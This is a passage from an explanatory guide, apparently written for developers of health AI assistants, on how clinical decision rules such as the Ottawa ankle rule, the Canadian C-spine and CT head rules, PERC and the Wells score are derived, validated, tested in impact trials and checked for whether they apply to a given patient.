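A researcher who insists on 100% sensitivity would have accepted the age item even if it had flagged all 85 remaining people without a fracture, and the rule would then have sent everyone for an X-ray. Requiring full sensitivity is a value judgment, because it means treating a missed fracture as infinitely worse than an unneeded X-ray. The Ottawa researchers did require it, and among the models that met it, they chose the one with the fewest findings.

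### Logistic regression and point scores

The main alternative is *logistic regression*, which gives each finding a weight and converts the total into a probability. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the example of a rule for nausea and vomiting after surgery:

*s* = −2.28 + 1.27 (if female) + 0.65 (if the person has had this problem or motion sickness before) + 0.72 (if a non-smoker) + 0.78 (if given opioids after surgery)

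risk = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s*))

A man with none of these findings has a risk of about 9%. If someone leaves out the minus sign on the first number when typing the formula into software, the man's risk comes out at 91%.

Researchers often turn the weights into points so that clinicians can add them up in their heads. With one point for each finding, a female non-smoker with no other findings scores two, and so does a male smoker with a history of motion sickness who receives opioids. The full formula puts her risk at 43% and his at 30%. Some scores keep more of the difference between weights. One syncope score listed by Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues gives four points for palpitations before the faint, two for fainting while lying down, and minus one for warning symptoms such as nausea. Software can use the original formula, so an AI assistant has little reason to round the weights.

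A formula also suits an assistant whose developer has already chosen a threshold, because the developer can compare the probability with it directly and change the threshold later. A list made by partitioning has its threshold built in. It also treats someone aged 54 and someone aged 55 as different kinds of patient, and the review advises against cutting continuous measures in this way because it discards information. But a list is much easier to check and explain, because a person can see exactly which finding led to the advice.

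Collecting plausible warning signs and counting them is worse than either method. Findings overlap, so a swollen, bruised and tender ankle might score three points for one piece of evidence. The Boston Syncope Rule combined 25 plausible findings without statistical selection. It reached 97% sensitivity and 62% specificity in its own study, but Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues judged it impractical and noted that nobody had validated it externally.

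### Overfitting

In the made-up example, the rule includes age because of one patient. If that patient had gone to a different hospital, the rule would have had only two findings and would still have caught every fracture in the study. *Overfitting* means building a rule around such coincidences, so that it performs well on the patients it was derived from and worse on new ones.

The risk that a finding matches the condition by chance grows with the number of findings tested and shrinks with the number of patients who have the condition. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten such patients for each candidate finding, including findings the researchers later discarded, since those could also have matched by chance. The Ottawa study fell far short of this standard, with 70 ankle fractures for 32 candidates, or about two each, and only one foot fracture for each candidate.

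The rule of thumb applies to regression, and it is uncertain. Some simulations found that fewer than ten events per candidate finding can be enough, while others found that rare findings need at least 20. Still, the number of events needed makes good derivation studies expensive. Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues planned to enrol 5,000 people who had fainted in order to get 125 serious outcomes, enough to support about 12 candidate findings at ten events each.

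A perfect score is also weaker evidence when it rests on few fractures. If a rule catches 70 fractures out of 70, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 96%, with 95% confidence, and for 32 out of 32 it could be as low as about 91%. Both figures assume that the researchers wrote the rule before seeing the data. The Ottawa researchers chose theirs because it fitted these patients, so the real uncertainty was larger. Radiopaedia's later figure of 97.5% is well within the range to expect after a first result of 100%.

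### Internal checks

Researchers can estimate the effect of overfitting without recruiting new patients. The simplest way is to derive the rule on two-thirds of the patients and test it on the rest, but this wastes data. A third of the Ottawa ankle fractures is about 23, and even if the rule caught all 23, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 88%.

*Bootstrapping* makes better use of the same patients, and *Methodological standards* describes it as the preferred method:

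1. From the 750 patients, draw 750 at random, putting each one back after drawing. Some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Derive a new rule from this sample, repeating every step, including the choice of findings.
3. Measure how well the new rule performs on its own sample and on the original 750.
4. Repeat this, typically 500 times, and average the difference between the two results.

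The average difference is called the *optimism*. If the new rules have an average specificity of 43% on their own samples and 39% on the original patients, the optimism is four percentage points, and the researchers should subtract it from the specificity they first measured. Researchers often take a shortcut by choosing the findings once and bootstrapping only the final rule, but this misses the overfitting that came from choosing the findings.

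Researchers can also limit overfitting in advance with *penalised regression*, which shrinks the weights toward zero and so makes the predicted risks less extreme. None of these methods shows how well a rule will work for different patients, because every sample comes from the same hospitals.

### Patients with missing findings

Some forms always come back incomplete. Dropping those patients is easy but can bias the rule, because they are rarely a random selection. A doctor is unlikely to ask someone with a badly deformed ankle to take four steps, for example. Suppose weight-bearing was blank for 40 of the 750 patients, and 15 of those 40 had fractures. Dropping all 40 would remove more than a fifth of the ankle fractures, including many of the worst, and distort the weight given to every finding associated with severe injury.

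The usual remedy for missing data is *multiple imputation*. Software fills each gap several times with plausible values, based on what the study recorded about that patient and others. The researchers fit the model to each completed copy of the data and combine the results, so the final estimates reflect the uncertainty about the missing values. The method normally assumes that the recorded information explains why the values are missing, which nobody can confirm from the data. It is still usually better than excluding patients with incomplete records.

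### Where clinical sense overrules the statistics

Software will use any finding that separates the groups. If the few fractures without bone tenderness all happened to be in left ankles, it could add "left ankle" to the rule. *Methodological standards* therefore recommends that researchers choose candidate findings from earlier evidence and clinical experience, before checking how each relates to the outcome. They may also keep a finding that is not statistically significant if other studies strongly support it.

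A finding can be a good predictor and still be useless for the decision. Hess and colleagues planned to record whether each patient arrived by ambulance, which may well predict heart attacks, but an assistant deciding whether to advise an ambulance cannot use it. Another syncope rule needs a rectal examination and a blood test that many hospitals did not have. Hess and colleagues say a rule should have a clear purpose, cover the findings clinicians would expect, and be short and easy to use. Meeting these criteria takes judgement and sometimes makes a rule less accurate.

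### What should make a reader distrust a derivation paper

Two current tools help with reading papers on prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that such a paper should report, whether the researchers used regression or machine learning. The list replaces a 2015 version and checks only whether the information is there. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for judging quality, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review that used the tool, explains that one poor rating among its four areas (participants, findings, outcome and analysis) is enough for a poor rating overall.

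Moons and colleagues report that reviews have consistently found that most studies of AI-based prediction models are poorly conducted, often because of small samples, mishandled missing data and uncorrected overfitting. But the original Ottawa study would also lose marks for its sample size and its age cut-off, and hospitals still use a refined version of its rule. A poor rating is therefore a reason to demand stronger evidence from new patients before using a rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule fails.

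The following are the main warning signs. Most correspond to questions in PROBAST+AI.

- The researchers selected patients by outcome, or do not explain which eligible patients they left out.
- The outcome is vague, depends on what doctors chose to do, or comes too long after the findings to be related to them.
- The people who recorded the findings knew the outcome, or the people who judged the outcome knew the findings.
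- The rule needs information that nobody has when the decision is due.
- The paper gives no kappa or other measure of agreement. PROBAST+AI has no separate question about this, but Hess and colleagues include it among their standards.
- There are few outcome events for the number of candidate findings, or the paper names only the findings that survived.
- The researchers split age or another continuous measure at whatever point fitted their data best.
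- They dropped patients with missing findings, or do not mention missing data.
- They report only how the rule performed on the patients used to derive it, or bootstrapped only the final version.
- They added copies of the rare cases to balance the data and did not correct the probabilities afterwards. If fractures go from 10% of the data to 50%, someone with a true risk of 1% appears to have a risk of about 8%, and an assistant using that number will over-triage.
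- The paper does not give the full formula or the exact wording of each item, which TRIPOD+AI requires so that others can test the rule.
- It does not explain what to do when a finding is unavailable, or how much expertise the user needs. TRIPOD+AI asks for both, and an assistant talking to someone at home will need both answers.

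## How a rule is validated, and whether using it reduces unneeded care

After deriving a rule, researchers still need to test whether it works on other patients and whether using it reduces unneeded care. A rule that works on other patients may still not reduce unneeded care. The Canadian CT head rule identified every important brain injury in a large trial, but the hospitals that adopted it ordered more scans than before.

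### From one hospital to many

The evidence for a rule usually builds up in four stages.

1. In internal validation, researchers retest the rule on the patients from whom they derived it, for example by bootstrapping.
2. In external validation at one site, doctors record the rule's findings for new patients. Ideally everyone then has the X-ray or scan, so the researchers can count what the rule would have missed.
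3. Validation at many sites repeats this with different patients, doctors and hospitals.
4. In an impact study, doctors act on the rule, and researchers compare the tests they order and the diagnoses they miss with what happens without it.

Ban, Emparanza and colleagues (2016), in *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation*, call an external validation narrow if the setting, patients or clinicians resemble those of the derivation study, and broad if all three differ. Yazdani and colleagues say a rule may fail in a new place because its developers overfitted it, because the patients or doctors in the derivation study were unusual, or because doctors elsewhere don't apply the whole rule.

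The Canadian C-spine rule, which helps doctors decide whether an alert, stable adult needs neck imaging after an injury, has been through all these stages. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007) report in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation* that the rule identified all 151 important neck injuries among the 8,924 patients in its derivation study. In new patients at nine hospitals, it identified 161 of 162 such injuries, with a specificity of 45%.

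That second count leaves out 845 patients whose doctors skipped one step of the rule, a test of how far the patient could move their neck. Seven of them had an important injury. If the doctors had cleared all seven, the rule's sensitivity would have been 95% instead of 99%. The 99% figure applies only when doctors complete every step, and they skipped this one in about one case in ten.

### The rule of three

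Validation studies often report that a rule missed nothing, and a simple formula shows how many misses such a result still allows. If the rule's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* people with the condition is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

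Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A rule that catches 100 out of 100 fractures could still miss 3% of fractures in the long run. In the made-up group of 1,000 injured ankles, a cleared person would have about a 1.3% risk of a fracture if the rule missed 3% of them.

Published intervals are usually slightly wider, about 3.7 ÷ *n*, because by convention they leave half of the 5% for error in the other direction. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* reports the first validation of the refined Ottawa rules, in which the rules detected all 50 ankle fractures and all 19 midfoot fractures. The lower limits for sensitivity were 93% for ankle fractures and 83% for midfoot fractures.

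Yazdani and colleagues examined 200 patients in Iran, 37 of whom had a fracture. The rule detected all 37, but with so few fractures in the study, it could still miss about 8% of fractures (3/37). It cleared 66 people, none of whom had a fracture, so the risk of fracture in people it clears could be as high as 4.5% (3/66). An easy mistake is to divide 3 by all 200 patients, which gives 1.5% and understates both figures.

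To rule out a miss rate above 1%, researchers need to test a rule on 300 true cases without a single miss. Finding that many cases takes about 2,000 patients for an ankle rule and 15,000 for a neck rule, because only about 2% of the patients in the neck studies had an important injury. If the rule misses one case, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of true cases, so researchers need 470 cases to rule out a miss rate above 1%.

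### The Ottawa ankle rule in other hospitals

Few rules have had as much external validation as the Ottawa ankle rule. Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues (2003), in *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*, pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients, 47 of whom had a fracture that the rule missed. Those 47 were 0.3% of all the patients, but 2% of the patients with fractures if about 15% had one. The pooled sensitivity ranged from 96.4% to 99.6%, depending on the group of studies.

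Bachmann and colleagues also calculated the *negative likelihood ratio*, which is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. Multiplying a person's odds of a fracture by this ratio gives their odds after a negative result. For the ankle, the ratio was 0.08. Someone with a 15% chance of a fracture has odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. A negative result reduces the odds to 0.014, or a risk of about 1.4%.

The ratio was worse in places where fractures were more common. If a person has a 15% chance of a fracture before the rule is applied, their risk after being cleared is 0.7% using the ratio from the quarter of studies with the lowest fracture rates, and 3.7% using the ratio from the quarter with the highest. So a developer who puts a local fracture rate into the residual-risk formula can't assume that the published sensitivity and specificity hold there.

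Specificity varied much more, from 10% to 79% across individual studies. In the group of 1,000 ankles, the rule would spare 85 people an unneeded X-ray at 10% specificity and about 670 at 79%. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly due to examiners' skill and how readily patients show pain.

A newer review, *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022), is less favourable. It pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%. Adding up the counts in its table shows that a few results account for most of the difference. The rule missed 130 of 1,400 fractures, and 113 of those misses came from two studies. Without those two, it missed 17 of 1,008, or 1.7%. One set of US records with a specificity of 2% also lowers the overall specificity from 37% to 25%.

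Dropping studies because their results differ from the rest would be a mistake, since they may show what happens when staff apply the rule badly or use it on unusual patients. One of the three papers to which Gomes and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity covered only military personnel. But a sensitivity of 91% is also a poor guide to how the rule would perform at any particular hospital, because sensitivity was much higher in most of the studies and much lower in a few.

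Anyone using numbers from this review should check them against the original studies. The abstract swaps the two likelihood ratios, so a developer who copied its "negative" ratio of 1.47 would conclude that a negative result makes a fracture more likely. The table also seems to attach some results to the wrong studies. For example, it lists nine fractures for *Sensitivity of the Ottawa rules* (1995), a US study with 93 ankle fractures.

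That US study, in which the rule missed five of the 93, was one of several early disappointments. An early validation in New Zealand also failed. Yazdani and colleagues argue that the unsuccessful studies had serious errors in method or did not use the "real" rules, and they cite a reply that the Ottawa group published in New Zealand's medical journal in 1995. This may well be a fair defence of the rule, but if doctors who set out to test a rule can end up testing a different one, a chatbot that paraphrases the rule's questions can also end up applying a different one.

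A rule's results also depend on which patients seek care. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical Value of the Ottawa Ankle Rules for Diagnosis of Fractures*, found fractures in 34% of 183 patients at a Shanghai hospital. They think many people with mild injuries used traditional Chinese medicine instead or stayed away because of the cost. The rule caught 61 of 63 fractures. The two it missed were among the 57 people it cleared (3.5%), and both were chips too small to count as significant under the Ottawa definition. People who ask a chatbot about an ankle probably have milder injuries on average than people in an emergency department, so fewer of those the rule cleared would have a fracture. But Bachmann and colleagues noted in 2003 that nobody had assessed the rule's usefulness even in primary care.

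### Study designs that exaggerate accuracy

Ban and colleagues compared 287 validation studies of many different rules to see which designs went with better results. They measured accuracy by the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds that a rule flags someone with the condition divided by the odds that it flags someone without it. Three features went with a ratio about twice as high:

- **Case-control design** (2.2 times as high). The researchers applied the rule after they already knew who had the condition.
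- **Differential verification** (2.0 times). Some patients had a different check from others, such as an X-ray for people the rule flagged and a phone call for people it cleared.
- **A small sample** (1.9 times). The study had fewer than 100 people with the condition, or fewer than 100 without it.

The ankle example shows what a doubling means. A sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 40% give a diagnostic odds ratio of about 33. If the true ratio is half that and the specificity is correct, the sensitivity is only 96%. The rule then misses 4% of fractures instead of 2%, and a cleared person's risk of fracture is 1.7% instead of 0.9%. Someone whose threshold is 1% would have to reject the rule.

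These averages have wide margins of error, so they are unsuitable for correcting a single study. For case-control designs, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.3. Narrow validation was also associated with better results, but this could easily be due to chance. The studies were also poorly reported. Only 7% described how the researchers made sure that people applied the rule accurately, for example by training them, and 72% did not make clear whether the assessors were blinded.

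Study design seems to matter less for the Ottawa rule. Bachmann and colleagues found only slightly worse results in the better-designed studies. Gomes and colleagues cite another review in which sensitivity was 99.4% in adults, and 96.4% when the reviewers kept only studies at low risk of bias. The second figure is uncertain, with a range of 84% to 99%.

X-rays are also an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues arranged CT scans for 21 patients the rule had flagged but whose X-rays looked normal, and five had a fracture. None of the patients the rule cleared had a CT scan, so the study cannot show whether they also had fractures that X-rays had missed.

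### Trials in which doctors used a rule

An accurate rule reduces unneeded care only if people follow it and were not already doing as well without it. The table shows how often doctors ordered imaging in the main impact studies. An arrow marks a change from before the rule was introduced to after.

| Rule | Study | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa ankle | 8 Canadian hospitals, before and after | 60.9% | 82.8% |
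| Ottawa ankle | 5 Paris hospitals, randomised | 98.0% → 78.9% | 98.5% → 99.0% |
| Canadian C-spine | 12 Canadian hospitals, randomised | 61.7% → 53.3% | 52.8% → 58.9% |
| PERC (clot in the lung) | 14 French hospitals, randomised | 13% | 23% |
| Canadian CT head | 12 Canadian hospitals, randomised | 62.8% → 76.2% | 67.5% → 74.1% |

The earliest Ottawa study, *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), was small. It compared one hospital that introduced the rule with one that did not. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the first and rose by 2% at the second.

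Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995), in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, then introduced the rules at eight hospitals with a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters. They compared 6,489 adults seen after the introduction with 6,288 from an earlier year. X-ray use fell at all eight hospitals, and by similar amounts among emergency doctors, family doctors and trainees. There were no control hospitals, so other changes over those years could have contributed to the fall.

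To look for missed fractures, the researchers phoned patients ten days after the visit. Of 1,301 who had gone home without an X-ray, seven turned out to have a fracture (0.5%), compared with three of 732 who had been X-rayed (0.4%). Doctors had applied the rule correctly in only one of the seven cases. All ten patients healed without lasting effects.

In the same trial, six of the 1,090 important fractures were in patients with a negative result on the rule. Doctors ordered X-rays for these patients anyway, mostly because the ankle was badly swollen, and found the fractures. An assistant that applied only the rule would have missed all six fractures.

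*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules in France* (Auleley, Ravaud and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial in Paris, where doctors had been X-raying practically everyone with an ankle injury. The rule cut X-ray requests by about a fifth. When the researchers later withdrew all support for the rule except the posters, the X-ray rate rose again, but only to 83.1%. *Implementation of Ottawa Ankle Rules in University Hospital Emergency Room* (Schiper, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023), a much smaller before-and-after study in Brazil, reports that the X-ray rate fell from 100% to 68%. Testing everyone is not perfectly safe either. While the Brazilian hospital was still X-raying everyone, two patients came back with fractures that staff had missed despite the X-rays.

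The C-spine trial provides stronger evidence because it had control hospitals and a second year of follow-up. In *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2009) paired 12 hospitals by how often they ordered neck imaging and randomly chose one of each pair to adopt the rule. Doctors at the adopting hospitals had to tick the rule's criteria, or give a reason for overriding it, before the imaging department would accept a request. Imaging fell at these six hospitals and rose at the other six. The following year, after the researchers had withdrawn their support, the imaging rates were 53.1% at the adopting hospitals and 61.7% at the others.

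No missed injuries were found in the trial. But the rule's 100% sensitivity is based on only 23 injuries, so the true figure could be as low as 85%, and the main evidence for the rule's safety is still the earlier validation. Doctors also interpreted the rule correctly for only 83% of patients, compared with about 97% for the ankle rule. A common mistake was to call an accident dangerous when it did not meet the rule's definition, which leads to extra imaging.

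PERC is a list of eight items used to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) reports a trial called PROPER, with 1,916 patients whom doctors already considered unlikely to have a clot. Each hospital used PERC for one period and its usual approach for another. During the PERC period, doctors sent patients home without further clot tests if they had none of the eight items. Patients spent an average of 36 minutes less in the emergency department during that period, and hospitals admitted fewer of them.

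Over the next three months, one patient in the PERC group was found to have a clot that doctors had missed, compared with none in the other group. The true difference was unlikely to exceed 0.8 percentage points, which is below the 1.5 the researchers had decided beforehand to accept. Doctors using PERC also diagnosed fewer clots at the first visit, 14 compared with 26. This may be chance, or extra scanning may find some small clots that would never have caused trouble. But about 9% of patients did not complete the trial, so a few later clots may have gone uncounted.

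*Systematic review of the effects of care provided* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found only 27 randomised trials of diagnostic rules, covering 14 conditions. Most of the trials used a management decision, such as whether to order a test, as their main outcome. Most also had a high or uncertain risk of bias in at least three of the six areas the reviewers checked.

### Why scans rose in the head injury trial

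The CT head rule is for adults with a minor head injury. Its trial used nearly the same methods as the C-spine trial, including the compulsory form, but scanning rose from 63% to 76% at the hospitals that adopted the rule. Scanning also rose at the control hospitals, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). The trial therefore shows that introducing the rule in this way did not reduce scanning, but it does not show that the rule caused more scanning.

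One explanation is that the hospitals had almost no scans they could safely cut. *Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients*, the plan for a later Australian trial, notes that the hospitals were already scanning 62.8% of patients. The rule's developers had estimated that 62.4% was about the lowest safe rate.

This explains why scanning did not fall, but not why it rose. Scanners were becoming easier to use, and some doctors said that in a crowded department it was quicker to scan a patient than to examine them thoroughly. The rise was largest at the community hospitals that adopted the rule, from 62% to 83%, compared with 63% to 71% at the teaching hospitals that adopted it (Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw, 2010, *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule*).

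Later attempts have had mixed results. According to *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use*, a review of ways to get doctors to use imaging rules, a second randomised trial added feedback to doctors and still did not reduce head scans. *Impact of the Canadian CT head rule* reports that the share of care-home residents who had a head scan after a fall dropped from 57% to 37%. But this was a before-and-after audit at one hospital, and staff also used a simple definition of minor head injury, which may explain some of the drop.

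Doctors' reluctance to use a rule is less of a concern for an AI assistant, because a developer can make software apply the rule every time, however crowded the hospital is. But the rule can still reduce unneeded care only where people would otherwise get more care than it calls for.

### Whether rules beat clinicians' judgement

Critics can point out that decision rules rarely improve on an experienced clinician. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons between a rule and clinicians' own judgement. In 36, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar share of diagnoses. The rule missed a larger share in eight and a smaller share in two, but in those two it also flagged more people who were well. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* notes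 that some researchers want this comparison made before any impact study, because a rule that adds nothing to judgement is not worth a trial.

Rules can increase testing where doctors already test sparingly. The best-known example is a study of children with head injuries in Australia and New Zealand. Its protocol, *A prospective observational study to assess the diagnostic accuracy*, describes a comparison of three well-regarded rules, one each from Canada, the UK and the US. The study enrolled 20,137 children at ten centres, according to *External validation of the Scandinavian guidelines*, which later used the same data. Doctors at these centres already scanned few children, so following the rules strictly could have led to more scans. Suppose doctors scan 10% of children and miss almost nothing, while a rule flags 30%. Following the rule would triple the number of scans with almost no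 gain in safety.

This is a good reason for an experienced emergency doctor to ignore some rules, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of an assistant, because the alternative there is seldom an experienced doctor's judgement. If the assistant would otherwise send everyone to hospital, a rule that only matches a good clinician is a large improvement. In the group of 1,000 people with ankle injuries, an assistant using the rule would send 657 to hospital instead of all 1,000.

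Using the rule could increase unneeded care if people would otherwise decide for themselves. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 would have gone for an X-ray without any advice. An assistant using the rule would more than double the number who go. Some of those extra visits would be worthwhile. If the 300 were no more likely than the others to have a fracture, they would include 45 of the 150 people with one, whereas the rule flags 147. But the rule would also send 510 people who have no fracture, compared with 255 if people decided for themselves. Whether an assistant reduces unneeded care therefore depends on what its users would have done otherwise, which none of these trials measured.

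To match a clinician, the assistant would also need the same findings. In most of these studies, a trained person examined the patient before anyone applied the rule.

### Fewer scans or fewer visits

All the impact studies described here counted X-rays or scans among people who had already come to hospital. Some also measured time in the department, cost or admissions. None tested whether people could safely stay at home, which is what most users ask an assistant. The closest evidence comes from telephone services such as NHS 111, where staff use protocols and judgement instead of validated rules.

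For a twisted ankle, the two questions are fairly close. If someone would go to hospital only to find out whether the ankle is broken, a negative result from the rule removes most of the reason to go. The benefit could also be larger than in the trials, because someone who stays home avoids the whole visit. Patients the Canadian doctors sent home without an X-ray still spent an average of 54 minutes in the emergency department, compared with 87 minutes for people who had an X-ray but no fracture.

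The gap is much wider for the other rules. The C-spine trial included only alert patients with normal vital signs, and a doctor had to assess them before deciding against imaging. Patients with a negative result did not need a neck scan, but they might still have needed care for another injury. PERC applies only after a doctor has judged a clot unlikely, and someone with chest pain may have a different emergency. An assistant could use either rule to explain why a doctor might not order a scan, but these trials do not support using them to tell someone to stay at home.

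Even for ankles, the trial results reflect more than the rule alone, because doctors examined the patients they sent home and were asked to give them an information sheet. Stiell and colleagues also advise telling every patient to have the ankle checked again if the pain or their ability to stand on it has not improved after five to seven days.

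## Deciding whether a rule applies to this person

Even a rule with good validation and a successful trial behind it can be wrong for the person asking, if that person differs from the patients in the studies. An assistant should therefore check the rule's scope before applying it, by answering five questions:

1. Did the studies include people of this age, with this person's medicines, other illnesses and, where relevant, pregnancy?
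2. Did the patients come from a similar setting, where the condition was about as common?
3. Is this the right time after the injury or the first symptom?
4. Can whoever collects the findings do what the examiners in the studies did?
5. Does the rule answer the question the person is asking?

If any answer is no, the assistant should not use the rule to tell someone they need less care. A developer can do most of the work of checking in advance by writing down each rule's scope. This is a possible record for the Canadian CT head rule.

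| | Scope of the Canadian CT head rule |
|---|---|
| Person | Aged 16 or over, not pregnant, with no bleeding disorder, no anticoagulants ("blood thinners") and no seizure since the injury |
| Setting | Emergency department patients with stable vital signs who lost consciousness, became disoriented or have amnesia |
| Time | Within 24 hours of the injury, with alertness scored at two hours |
| Examiner | A clinician who can score alertness and recognise signs of a skull fracture |
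| Question | Does this person need a head scan? |

The exclusions come from Core EM's summary of the derivation study, and the definition of a minor head injury comes from *Tips from Other Journals*, a column in a US family medicine journal. The 24-hour limit comes from *Comparison of the Canadian CT head rule and the new orleans criteria*, a later study in Turkey.

Papers often omit details about where and on whom a rule was tested. Of the 287 validation studies that Ban and colleagues reviewed, 84% did not adequately describe how patients came to the study site, and 41% did not adequately describe its location. If no paper mentions pregnant women, it is safest to assume that the rule has not been validated in them.

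### Age, medicines and other illness

The researchers who derived the CT head rule excluded people on anticoagulants, who bleed more easily. Uccella, Riboni and colleagues (2024), in *Use of the Canadian CT head rule for patients on anticoagulant/anti-platelet therapy*, tested the rule on 509 people in Switzerland who were taking anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin. By their count, it flagged 23 of the 24 who had bleeding in the head, and they concluded that it might work for people on these drugs. But because the study included only 24 people with bleeds, the rule could still miss up to 18% of such cases.

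A bigger problem with the study is that the researchers seem not to have applied the rule's age item consistently. The rule flags everyone aged 65 or over, and at least 471 of the 509 people were that old, yet the researchers counted only 387 as flagged. The one patient whose bleed the rule supposedly missed was 74, so the rule as written would have flagged her. It would also have cleared at most 38 people, so it could hardly have reduced scanning in this group.

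Cancer causes a similar problem for the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the leg. The score adds one point each for findings such as active cancer, a swollen calf and recent major surgery, and subtracts two if another diagnosis is at least as likely. *Exclusion of deep vein thrombosis using the Wells rule* (Geersing, Zuithoff and colleagues, 2014) combined the records of 10,002 patients from 13 studies. Among people who scored 1 or less and had a negative D-dimer (a blood test for traces of clotting), 1.2% had a clot. Among those with cancer, the figure was 2.2%, though the estimate is uncertain (0.5% to 8.6%). Only 9% of cancer patients had both a low score and a negative D-dimer, compared with 29% of all patients.

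A rule can count an illness and still be unsafe for people who have it. The Wells score, for example, gives a point for cancer but is unsafe for patients with cancer. It was safe for patients with an earlier clot only when one extra point was added to their score.

Sources may also disagree about whom a rule covers. NHS Scotland and Radiopaedia give different age limits for the Ottawa ankle rule, and GPnotebook's *Ottawa Rules regarding requirement for ankle X-ray* gives a third range, 3 to 55 years. The upper limit may be left over from the original rule's age criterion.

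The evidence in small children is limited. De Carvalho, Marcolino and Daleffe (2025) applied the Ottawa rule to the records of 144 Brazilian patients aged 2 to 16, and it missed none of the 29 who had fractures. With so few fractures, the true miss rate could still be about 10%, and the average age was ten, so the result is weak evidence for toddlers.

Reduced sensation, for example from diabetes, is a more serious reason not to use the ankle rule, because most of its items depend on feeling pain. Someone with numb feet could walk four steps on a broken ankle and report no tenderness, and under the rule they would not be sent for an X-ray.

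### How common the condition is in that setting

A rule that is safe in one setting can be unsafe in another because more people there have the condition. If a rule with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% is applied to 1,000 patients, 7% of whom have a clot in the lung, it misses 2.8 of the 70 clots and clears 232.5 of the 930 people without one. The residual risk among the people it clears is 2.8 ÷ 235.3, or 1.2%. If 21% have a clot, the rule misses 8.4 clots and clears 197.5 people without one, so the residual risk rises to 8.4 ÷ 205.9, or 4.1%.

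| Pre-test probability | Residual risk if cleared | Risk if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 7% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 21% | 4.1% | 25.4% |

At 7%, the rule is worth using if a missed clot is less than about 83 times as bad as an unneeded test. At 21%, the limit falls to about 24 times.

These figures are close to those for PERC, the eight-item list for ruling out a clot in the lung. PERC clears patients who are under 50, have a pulse below 100 and a blood oxygen level above 94%, are not coughing up blood, and have no swelling in just one leg, no recent surgery or injury, no earlier clot and no oestrogen treatment. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 23 studies and compared emergency patients who had come without a referral with patients whom a doctor had referred for a suspected clot.

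| PERC, combined with a low clinical score | Came on their own | Referred by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 7% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Specificity | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| Patients cleared | 21% | 10% |
| Clots among those cleared | 1.1% | 6.0% |

PERC detected a slightly larger share of clots in referred patients than in the other setting, but the referred patients it cleared were five times as likely to have one. A developer who compared only the sensitivities would wrongly conclude that PERC is safer for referred patients. About 1.2% of patients are found to have a clot within three months of a normal CT scan, so a risk of 1.1% is about as good as scanning everyone.

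An earlier study, *The pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC) rule does not safely exclude pulmonary embolism* (2011), supports the same warning. Of its 1,675 emergency patients, 21.3% had a clot, as did 5.4% of those whom PERC cleared. Restricting the rule to patients who scored low on another clinical scale did not help, as 6.4% of those it cleared had a clot.

An assistant can easily run into this problem. For example, a GP might tell a 40-year-old with chest pain to go to hospital because of a possible clot, and the person might then ask the assistant whether the trip is necessary. That person belongs in the right-hand column, and a negative PERC result does not justify staying home.

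However, one can blame the setting too quickly. *Wells Clinical Prediction Rule for DVT in Primary Care* (Lin, 2006) summarises a study of 1,295 patients at 110 Dutch general practices. Of the patients with a low-risk Wells score, 12% had a clot in the leg. Among low-risk patients who also had a normal D-dimer, 2.9% had a clot, a rate the researchers considered too high. They called for a separate rule for primary care.

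The larger analysis by Geersing, Zuithoff and colleagues found the score with a D-dimer test equally safe in general practice and in hospital. They suggest that the Dutch result was due to the patients' histories. About 24% of the Dutch patients had a suspected repeat clot, for which the original score is unsafe, compared with 15% in a later study that found the score safe. A developer who had recorded "not valid in general practice" would have excluded many people for whom the score works and overlooked the risk to patients with a suspected repeat clot.

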